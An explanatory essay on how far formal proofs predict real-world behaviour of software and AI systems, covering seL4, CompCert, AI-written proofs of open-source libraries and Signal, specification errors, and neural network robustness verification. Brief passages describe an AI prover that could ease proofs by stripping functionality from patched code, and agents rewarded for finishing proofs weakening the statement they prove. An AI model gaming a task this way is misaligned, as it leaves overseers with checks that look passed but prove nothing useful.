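# How far provable properties of AI systems predict their behaviour in real-world conditions

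## What a proof says and what a prediction needs

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property, usually with a computer checking each step. John McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) says that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in the late 1940s. Chip makers adopted a largely automatic version in the 1990s. Formal verification is attractive for artificial intelligence because people want to know what an AI system will do before they use it, and a theorem looks like the strongest possible answer.

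For most of its history, formal verification took too much work for ordinary use. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. AI systems now write such proofs. The programmer Alperen Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that they have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. How much assurance the phrase gives therefore matters more than it used to.

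### One small program

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. It compares the item (the key) with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Two numbers, low and high, mark the part left to search, and the middle is (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

A proof of correctness needs a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. Here it might read: given a list in ascending order and a key, the program returns a position where the key appears, or reports that there is none. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step. The invariant here is that if the key is in the list, it lies in the stretch between low and high. This is true at the start, when the stretch is the whole list. If the middle entry is smaller than the key, so is everything to its left, because the list is sorted, so moving low to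 just past the middle cannot exclude the key. The same reasoning applies to moving high when the middle entry is larger than the key. Each round shortens the stretch, so the search must end, either by finding the key or with an empty stretch, in which case the invariant implies that the key is not in the list.

Jon Bentley proved a program of this kind correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, and tested it as well. Two decades later the software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it sat for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. An ordinary integer variable in Java cannot hold anything above 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.2 billion entries and the key is near the far end. By the fourth round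 low is 1,050,000,000 and high is 1,199,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which the machine stores as −2,044,967,297. Half of that is not a position in any list, and the program crashes. (Computing the middle as low + (high − low) / 2 avoids the problem.)

The argument about the invariant is correct for whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a variable in the machine can only hold numbers up to a certain size. The proof therefore assumes, among other things, that low + high fits into a variable. A proof's assumptions are everything it takes as given about the hardware, software, inputs and surroundings. A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a proved statement that the specification is met if the assumptions hold. Nobody in the 1980s expected lists of a billion entries, but by 2006 they were common at Google, and the assumption had become false even though the program had not changed.

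Much of the proving can be left to a verifier, a program that tries to decide whether a system meets its specification. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true property in its scope. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is therefore sound. Soundness is also relative to the model of the system, so a sound verifier that assumed unbounded whole numbers would have approved Bentley's program.

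A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything but that the proof itself does not check. McCarthy lists what can still go wrong after a successful proof: the machine may break, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) or the verifier may have errors, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Engineers can shrink this base, but no one has eliminated it. Vardi explains in *Program Verification* that the proof assistant Isabelle rests on a small logical core, so people need to trust only that core and not every proof that passes through it.

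### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Bentley could at least reason from the program's text, where every line had a purpose. A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, is instead a very long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero. It repeats these steps through many layers. The weights typically start out random. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. Engineers choose the examples and write the training procedure, but the network learns its behaviour. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

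A trained network is a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it, using programs called neural network verifiers. The specification is often harder to supply than the proof. "The list is in ascending order" can be written in one line of symbols, but no one knows how to write "this picture shows a pedestrian" that way.

### Three kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of quite different strengths. The strongest kind covers every input in some set, but nothing outside it. For example, binary search returns the right answer for every sorted list short enough that low + high fits in the variable that stores it.

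A weaker kind of guarantee bounds the probability of failure. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) discusses an early example, Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. In the now standard form of the test, each round uses a random choice, and a number that is not prime passes with probability at most one in four. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion. This bound holds for any number because the randomness comes from the algorithm's own choices. Many probabilistic guarantees for AI systems are instead about inputs drawn at random from some population, and they hold only while the inputs keep coming from that population.

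Testing provides a measurement, though people often call it a guarantee. A failed test shows that a bug exists, while a passed test covers only one case. Keles writes that proofs make "for all" claims and tests make "there exists" claims. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in a thousand times. Testing at this scale cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion, so people turn to proof when the stakes are high. Bloch himself concluded that programmers need both proof and testing.

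### "If A, then P" and "B will happen"

A proof establishes that a system has property P if assumptions A hold. A prediction is an unconditional claim that some event B will happen in the world, such as a car stopping before it hits anyone. The proof doesn't show that A is true or that P brings about B, so someone has to show both before using it to predict B.

A little probability theory shows what this costs. Let H be some harm, and let A stand for all the assumptions together, including the assumption that P rules out the harm. Suppose the proof shows that when A holds, H has probability at most e. By the law of total probability,

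Pr(H) = Pr(H | A) · Pr(A) + Pr(H | not A) · Pr(not A).

In the first product, Pr(H | A) is at most e and Pr(A) is at most 1. In the second, Pr(H | not A) is at most 1. Therefore

Pr(H) ≤ e + Pr(not A).

If e is one in a billion and people are 99% sure of the assumptions, the bound is 0.000000001 + 0.01, or about one in a hundred. Improving the proof until e is one in a trillion barely changes the bound, but raising confidence in the assumptions from 99% to 99.9% cuts it tenfold. Even a proof that harm is impossible (e = 0) gives a bound no better than the chance that an assumption is false.

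This is only an upper limit, since a failed assumption need not cause harm. Most Java programs with the faulty binary search ran for years without trouble. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works through a case with more realistic figures. A report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones.

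Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but they argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only one in ten thousand. But two proofs that rely on the same compiler or the same model of the road are not independent, and can fail together.

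Ord and colleagues also sort the flaws in such arguments into errors of theory, model and calculation. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but Bentley's error was one of model.

### What has to be true in between

McCarthy gives the example of a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether the last aircraft has cleared the runway, and tells pilots when they may come in. A specification could cover the program's outputs, requiring that it never give clearance while the runway is occupied. Whether the program obeys that rule is a mathematical question. A specification could also require the program to have a certain effect on the world, such as planes landing safely, but showing that it does so requires assumptions about sensors, radios, aircraft and pilots. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim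 at guarantees about effects. Getting from a theorem about the outputs to a forecast about the planes takes at least five premises.

1. The proved property is the right one. A program that never clears anybody to land also obeys the rule about the runway, until the planes run out of fuel.
2. The running system is the one in the proof. The compiler must have translated the program faithfully, and the processor must work as its manual describes.
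3. The inputs are among those the proof covers. A proof that takes correct sensor readings for granted is silent about a fogged sensor.
4. The model of the world is accurate. Pilots do as the tower tells them, and no aircraft turns up that is not using the system.
5. All of this stays true over time, through software updates, new aircraft and changes in how people use the airport.

The chance that at least one premise fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If people are 99% sure of each of five premises, that sum is 5%, so the inequality gives a bound of about 5% on the chance of harm, however good the proof is.

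### Can anyone prove a running program correct?

Some critics have argued that, because of these gaps, no one can prove anything about a program running in the real world. They were disputing a 1969 claim by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, that once a program, its compiler and the hardware had been proved correct, people could predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

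De Millo and colleagues made the first attack in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another, generalising it and using it, rather than by checking formal steps. Errors come out along the way, though a famous false proof of the four-colour theorem lasted eleven years. Since nobody will ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, they concluded that this process cannot work on it and that it should not be trusted. This part of their case has become less convincing. McCarthy answers that the pioneers always expected such proofs to be too long and dull for people, and meant computers to check them. Vardi thinks the social process is still necessary, but that with a tool like Isabelle it need only cover the small core. De Millo and Lipton stood by their paper at an online event in 2021, according to Computational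 Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

Their other arguments have lasted better. People's requirements for a program start out informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other involves an informal step that no proof can cover. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof of one version may not hold for another that differs by one line. The social argument has also returned, now applied to proofs generated by AI. When seL4 was a rarity, other experts scrutinised exactly what its developers had proved. Keles worries that this kind of review cannot keep up with proofs that AI produces in bulk, and wants people to say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified".

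*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, argues that a program proved correct can still fail in the real world because the model behind it leaves something out. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof of correctness would not have helped, Smith argues, because it relates a program to a specification, and the designers would have based both on a model that omitted the moon. He therefore wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead. Even within the model, a specification may not capture what its writer intended. A program required to find two numbers whose product is 14 may correctly return 1 and 14, and if 1 is ruled out, it may return −1 and −14. Smith thought proofs were worth attempting because the attempt often exposes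 muddled thinking, but he regarded them as at best extra insurance on top of experience in real use.

James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went furthest. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, about which deduction can give certainty, whereas a program running on a machine is a physical cause, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists protested in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), that no one in the field was claiming absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer retorted that Hoare had claimed exactly that. Much later, Peter Ladkin replied in *Fetzer* (2019) that every running program provably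 meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the claim that no program can be verified, but such a specification rules out no behaviour, so proving that a program meets it doesn't help predict what the program will do.

The most convincing answer came from the logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He argued that verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and they apply to the machine as far as the model fits, just as a calculated orbit applies to a satellite. If that uncertainty made verification pointless, the rest of applied mathematics would be pointless too. Barwise had quoted another of Hoare's claims, that deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it, but had left out Hoare's qualification "in any given environment". When a reader complained, Barwise replied that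 restoring the words would not settle the dispute, because Fetzer is right if "environment" means the physical surroundings and Hoare is right if it means a mathematical model of them. On Hoare's reading, the proof is as useful as the model is accurate.

The worth of a proof is therefore a matter of degree, and it varies widely. Engineers have very good models of logic circuits but poor models of the people who use a program and the places where it ends up. Barwise noted that many of the "bugs" in released software come from situations that nobody had thought to put in the model, rather than from programming errors.

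## Verified software in use, and whether the right property was proved

Ordinary software provides the longest record of people relying on proofs in practice. A few verified systems have run for years while testers and attackers looked for faults in them. Almost all the faults they found were in the specification or the trusted base, not in the code that the proof covers.

### seL4, on paper and in the air

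The kernel of an operating system decides which program may use which part of memory, so a fault there undermines everything that runs on top of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the C code of their microkernel implements an abstract specification. They wrote down in formal logic what each request to the kernel should do, then showed that the specification allows everything the C code does from any state it can reach. Computer scientists call this refinement, and it lets people reason about the specification instead of the code. The seL4 project lists buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks among the errors that its proofs exclude. Later work extended the proof to the binary code on some processors. It also added proofs of two security properties, integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and confidentiality (nobody reads data without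 permission).

Work on the proof exposed well over a hundred faults in the C code and a similar number in the specification. Klein and colleagues still assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct. A later check of the compiled binary removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The seL4 project still lists direct memory access among its assumptions. A network card, for example, can write to memory without going through the processor, so a badly configured card could overwrite the kernel.

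seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* makes the reasonable defence that a complete list of assumptions leaves people a few small things to examine instead of thousands of lines of code. They do have to examine them, though, and they have to check which seL4 they have. At one stage only the version for a single ARM platform had the full set of proofs, according to a caveats file in the seL4 source code. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel, and that "verified" does not mean "0 bugs".

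The hardest public test of the seL4 kernel came in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Contractors rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and DARPA brought in a red team, a group of friendly attackers, to break in. The red team took over the quadcopter easily before the rebuild but failed afterwards, even with access to the source code. For the helicopter, the attackers had six weeks and started with access to a Linux system that handled non-critical work such as the camera. They could crash that system, but seL4 kept it separate from the flight controls, and they never broke out of it.

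This is good evidence that the isolation held in practice, but weaker evidence about the effect of proof itself, because the contractors changed several things at once. They also wrote much of the new code in languages that exclude common memory errors and redesigned the system so that a fault in one part could not easily spread. Nobody proved the whole aircraft correct or flew the new design with an unverified kernel for comparison.

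In January 2018, researchers announced a family of attacks that exploited the processor itself. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. In one type of attack, called Spectre, the attacker typically gets the processor to guess that a position in an array is valid when it is not. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the array, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of a table, then discards both results. To find the byte, the attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest because it is still in the cache.

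None of this contradicts the confidentiality theorem. Its mathematical model contains no clock, so nothing in the model can leak through timing, and seL4's developers had said that they left timing out. A related flaw, Meltdown, was worse in one respect, because it let ordinary programs on many Intel chips read the kernel's memory, which the processor's published description ruled out. As with the moon over Thule, the error was in the model, and more proofs would not have found it. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of seL4 that wipes the cache and similar leftover state when it switches between programs that must not share secrets. This works only to the extent that the processor provides a way to wipe that state.

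### Faults at the edges

Compilers show more clearly what a proof adds, because a verified compiler can be compared with unverified ones that do the same job. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria developed CompCert, a verified C compiler. They proved that if a C program has a defined meaning and CompCert turns it into machine code, the machine code does only what the program allows.

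Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and several other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers.

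Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too. Some were in its front end, the part that reads the program text, which the proof did not cover at the time. Others came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a field that can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced code with −44,432 in that field. After the developers fixed these bugs, tests that took about six years of processor time found no other program that CompCert translated wrongly. CompCert also had none of the errors in the middle stages of translation that Yang and colleagues had found in every other compiler, so for those stages the proof predicted the test results very well.

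Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three projects that had produced verified systems for storing data across several computers. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For instance, an oversized message could crash a server. Another three bugs were in specifications, and the last two were in the verification tools, where a fault can let an incorrect program pass.

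Newer projects have also found bugs in the software and models that verification relies on. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fed random inputs to an implementation of the compression library zlib that had a proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, about xv6, a small, 6,657-line operating system kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor, which was part of the proof's trusted base, and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

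These counts are not failure rates, and they come from mostly small systems, many of which specialists had spent years on. Still, a forecaster can use them to decide which assumptions to doubt first. In the inequality Pr(H) ≤ e + Pr(not A), the chance e of harm despite true assumptions has turned out to be about as small as the proofs implied. Most problems have come from false assumptions, the Pr(not A) term, especially where verified code interacts with unverified code or hardware.

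### Turning tests into theorems

All this concerns only a few systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes libraries, meaning it runs them on many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each library, developers write one or more harnesses, small programs that pass the input to the library. The two companies compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. A tool then combined the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate the entire theorem automatically. The theorem is that for every input under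 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places things in memory.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. When Claude hit a real bug, it patched the library, the tool generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved that instead. Claude could therefore make a proof easier by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to guard against this, the companies penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

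The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are the places where harnesses start. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, three times the length of the original seL4 proof. The whole project took a few weeks, during which Claude found hundreds of bugs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

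Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. A proof covers all possible values at once, so it can reach bugs that random testing misses. Suppose a library crashes only if a certain four-byte field holds one particular value. A purely random test hits that value about once in 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, which takes 50 days on average at a thousand tests a second. If the field has eight bytes, it takes more than 500 million years. Real fuzzers do much better because they track which inputs reach new parts of the code and build on those, but they offer no assurance about the inputs they never tried.

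EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists considerable limits on the proofs: a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and modelled Linux behaviour. It also notes that the libraries may have other bugs. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem covers only the patched version, not the copies people already have. The proofs are also for RISC-V processors, which most servers and laptops do not use. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a first proof of this kind for the much more common x86 design, which is harder to model.

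Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles also points out that programs in many languages compile to the same set of machine instructions, so one model covers them all. But people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles thinks is a lot to trust.

### A true theorem about a faulty library

The harness creates a subtler limit, because its author wrote it to feed the library random data quickly and never meant it as a specification. Lim and colleagues use an example library that hands out data in pieces to show what can go wrong. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes, then for another 40. Only 24 are left, so the library should return 24. But it mistakenly compares the request with the total of 64 instead of the remaining 24, so it copies the full 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end.

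The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Before the first read, the total amount of data equals the amount remaining, so the mistake has no effect. The theorem that this harness never crashes is therefore true for every input up to 64 MB, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of it. But any program that reads twice, which this kind of library is designed to allow, can trigger the bug.

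Lim and colleagues propose a verification harness that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out any sequence that the library's rules permit. Every permitted way of using the library corresponds to some input, so a proof about all inputs covers every program that follows the rules when calling the library. The harness has to exclude sequences that break the rules, such as reading before opening, because they would make it crash even if the library had no bugs.

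Someone therefore has to specify the rules. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to extract them from the code and documentation, and expressed the rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen before what. They then checked the harnesses by hand. This check is important because if an agent wrongly concluded that nobody may read twice, the harness would exclude the second read and the theorem would again fail to cover the bug. The new theorems are also harder to prove, because they involve sequences of any length and the state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge for others.

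### Proving that messages stay secret

"Never crashes" means much the same for every program, so people can specify it without working out what a particular library is for. But proving it doesn't cover most of what users care about, such as whether a messaging app sends messages to the right person.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messenger Signal down to machine instructions. It gives the length of the Lean proof as over three million lines, while press reports put it at more than six million. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), human experts decided what to prove and the agents did the proving. The work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code.

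DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was unsafe. This test is valuable because it checks the specification as well as the prover. If the specification had been too weak to rule out these bugs, the altered code would have passed. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known types.

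This proof, again, covers less than the headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it concerns a harness for sessions and messages between two people, and leaves out the rest of Signal's library. Someone could also read messages on an unlocked phone without violating any cryptographic guarantee.

Software that implements a published standard is a convenient middle case between these two projects. OpenNET reports that Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. Experts had done much of the specification work decades earlier, but most software has no such document.

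### How to sort a list by throwing it away

When a proof took years, people thought hard about the statement before they started and reread it many times as they worked. An AI agent can now prove a statement that no person has read closely. The proof assistant checks only whether the proof is valid, so it can't catch a statement that means the wrong thing. The effort needed to prove a statement has fallen sharply, and far more than the effort needed to decide what to prove, so more of the risk now lies in that decision.

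Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification in a line or two, because an empty list has no entries out of order.

A correct specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each value exactly as many times as the input does. If the specification requires only ascending order and the same length as the input, the program can satisfy it by returning a list of zeros. If it also requires every entry in the output to occur somewhere in the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1.

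A specification for sorting can still permit a program that takes a century to finish. If it only restricts what the program returns, it also permits one that never returns anything. And if the entries are text, "10" comes before "9" alphabetically but after it numerically, so someone has to know which order the customer meant. Sorting is about as easy to specify as any task, and nobody could write down the correct behaviour of a web browser this way.

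### When AI writes the specification

An obvious response is to have AI write the specifications as well. Researchers call this task intent formalisation. It means taking what somebody wants, which is usually only described in ordinary language or still an idea in their head, and turning it into a precise statement that a machine can check. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that current systems often get this wrong. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but most of their figures come from other people's research.

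In one example, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, and asked for a formal version. The correct value is 9 times 5, or 45. The system wrote the claim down correctly except that it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any statement follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. The researchers found silent changes like this in every specially trained system they tested, and the systems that were best at formalising correct statements made them most often.

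In another study, an AI agent produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The proof assistant accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning, so about a third of the statements that passed the automatic check were wrong. The same problem occurs in published work. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that accompanied a batch of OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem in the paper.

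In software verification, the description of the program can be wrong, as well as the description of what it should do. In a test for the SysMoBench benchmark, Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude largely reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by the leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the real code. A proof about a formal model that doesn't match the code applies to a different program from the one in use.

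These figures describe particular systems at particular times, and better models will probably improve on them. But improvement alone may not remove the difficulty. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement it has to prove, and a more capable agent will find less obvious ways to do so. Using a second AI as a judge only partly helps. In one study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

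The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on examples. Given the input 3, 1, 2, a good specification of sorting must accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. This test would have caught every bad specification of sorting above, but it doesn't cover cases the tester did not think of. DeepMind applied the same idea to a much larger program when it reinserted bugs. To guard against impossible assumptions, a reviewer can require at least one concrete case that satisfies them. The example about powers of three would have failed this check because no value of x satisfies its assumptions.

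To make sure the model matches the program, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating one into the other mechanically by fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every error it caused. They also suggest running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, much as Csmith does with compilers. Another option is to skip the separate model and prove properties of the compiled program itself, as Anthropic and DeepMind did. None of these methods can show that a specification covers everything people want, because that would require a complete list of what they want.

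### Verified properties

Because of these difficulties, Keles advises people to name the properties they verified and list what they took on trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". For decades the label did little harm. When someone called CompCert a verified compiler, others assumed the theorem was substantial, because the researchers' reputations depended on it. Even so, Keles points out that CompCert and seL4 had bugs. Now anyone with access to a good model can produce a proof, so a buyer can no longer infer from the label alone that anybody has thought hard about the statement being proved.

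The evidence from 2026 supports Keles. Claude proved that one way of calling a patched copy of libexpat never crashes on inputs under 64 MB, given specific models of RISC-V and Linux. The summary "Claude verified libexpat" would lead readers to expect something quite different.

Keles is nonetheless very optimistic about formal verification, and so are many others. Kleppmann argues that proof is among the best uses for AI models because they make things up, since the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof of correctness than code written by hand. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that programmers no longer understand much of the code that AI agents write for them, so they need some other reason to trust it.

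Verification can also find bugs when the final theorem has little value. The head of Anthropic's coding product had Claude formalise one of the company's programs, and a few short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the program to be correct. A bug report requires much less trust than a proof because anyone can check it by running the program.

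How far the optimism should extend depends on the software. Keles compares a program to a car. A database is like the engine, because engineers can define its job exactly. The user interface is like the seat, because designers have guidelines and customers have preferences but there is no formula for the right design. Proofs have done best with software of the first kind, namely kernels, compilers, compression and cryptography. Whether a chatbot will mislead its users is a question of the second kind, and a harder one than most because the harm happens to people and not in the software.

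## How properties of neural networks are proved

Some properties of neural networks are narrow enough to specify in one line. The most studied of these is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Researchers developed many of their proof methods for this property, but the same methods can prove others.

### The local robustness problem

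Take a network that classifies pictures. Its input x is a list of brightness values. Its output is a list of scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i. Pick a picture x*, and let c be the network's answer for it. In essentially the form that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give, the task is to prove that

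f_c(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0 for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x − x*‖ is the distance between the two pictures, usually measured as the largest change to any single brightness value, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps and ε is 1/255, each value may stay the same or move up or down by one step. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 brightness values, so even this ε allows far too many pictures to test, a number with 1,466 digits.

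This specification requires only that the network give inputs near x* the same answer it gives x*. It therefore needs no definition of a pedestrian, but a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still satisfy it.

### Bounds and lost correlations

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are x1, between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2, between −0.1 and 0.1. It computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 − h2 + 0.3,

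where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative values with zero. Think of y as the right class's lead over its only rival. We want to prove that y is always positive.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. The sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The difference x1 − x2 has the same range. Neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and h1 and h2 both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest possible y is then 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative numbers, the verifier must return "unknown".

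The property is nevertheless true. ReLU changes nothing here, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.3 = 2·x2 + 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The interval method found correct ranges for h1 and h2 but went wrong by treating them as independent, when both depend on x1. To get y = −0.1, h1 must be 0.8, which happens only when x1 is 0.9, and h2 must be 1.2, which happens only when x1 is 1.1, so no input can produce that output.

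Better methods keep some of this information. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns. Let x1 = 1 + 0.1a and x2 = 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Then h1 = 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b and h2 = 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b. When we subtract h2 from h1, a cancels, leaving y = 0.3 + 0.2b, which gives the exact range.

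Zonotopes lose precision when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is a bent line, and a zonotope can only enclose it in a straight band, from z/2 to z/2 + 1/2. Each such neuron adds slack, which builds up from layer to layer. Related methods, such as CROWN, bound each neuron by straight lines above and below, and newer versions adjust the slopes of these lines to get the tightest result.

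All these methods are sound, because the computed range always contains the true one, but they are incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a property that holds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says they "can make stupid mistakes" when the computed range is too loose, but work well in practice.

### Exact answers and what they cost

An exact method searches for a counterexample. It encodes the network as a set of constraints, adds the negation of the property (here, y ≤ 0), and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. If the solver finds such values, they include an input that breaks the property. If it shows that none exist, the property is true.

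The only awkward constraints are the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(z), and z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Mixed-integer programming adds a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

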